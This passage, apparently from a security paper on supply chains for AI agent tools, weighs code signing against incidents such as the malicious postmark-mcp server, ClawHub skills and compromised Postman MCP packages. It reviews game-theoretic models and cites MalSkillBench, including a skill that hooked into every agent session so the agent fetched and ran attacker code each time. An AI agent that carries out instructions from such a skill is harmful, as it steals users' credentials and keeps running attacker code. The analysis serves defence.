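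Signatures would probably not have stopped either of the main incidents. The developer of postmark-mcp would have signed the malicious version himself, and npm would have added its signature as it had for the first fifteen versions. Each of the twelve accounts on ClawHub could have signed its own skills. A rule that only Postmark may sign tools with "postmark" in the name would have blocked postmark-mcp, but somebody has to decide who owns each name. Signatures do provide a record of who published what, which makes deposits and identity checks easier to enforce.

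A third incident involved a trusted publisher. In November 2025, three npm versions of an MCP server from Postman, a maker of software development tools (unrelated to Postmark), turned out to be malicious. They carried the company's own prefix, which outsiders can't normally use. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) links them to reports on Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm then spreading through npm packages. A user who followed the usual advice to install only from known publishers would still have been at risk.

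A second signature helps in such a case only if the attacker can't use the publisher's signing key. If the attacker controls the publisher's npm account but not the key, users' software can reject the new version. But the malicious version will carry a valid signature if the attacker controls an automated build system that holds the key, or if the publisher itself turns malicious. In either of those cases, the defender has to rely on measures that don't depend on who published the tool, such as delaying the update or restricting what the tool can access.

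### Which of these models are about agents' tools?

Most of the multi-player theory in this section comes from outside research on AI agent tools. Kunreuther and Heal wrote about airlines, and Chan and colleagues tested their methods on a map of the networks that make up the internet. The calculations for rug pulls and update delays are illustrations, and the Dependabot figures come from ordinary software projects.

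The games by Lanier and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues are about agents, but each assumes one defender with one set of payoffs. Mittal's market for lemons separates providers from the callers who depend on them, but only in words. Recent work on supply chains for agents' tools is more often about security than about games. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, distinguish a malicious publisher, a user and an agent that faithfully follows a skill's instructions. They don't assign payoffs to any of the three because they aim to detect malicious skills before installation.

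Borrowing from package registries is reasonable in one respect, because the attackers' gains and the registry's choices are likely to be similar. *MalSkillBench* found that most of the malicious skills it examined were ordinary supply-chain malware in a new form, with familiar aims such as stealing credentials.

An attack through a skill may last longer than one through a package. Malicious packages usually run when somebody installs them or a program loads them. One skill in *MalSkillBench* instead attached itself to the start of every agent session, so the agent fetched and ran the attacker's code each time, even if the user never used the skill again. In a model based on packages, the attacker's income might stop when the user stops using the tool. With a skill like this one, it continues until somebody finds the change to the agent and undoes it.
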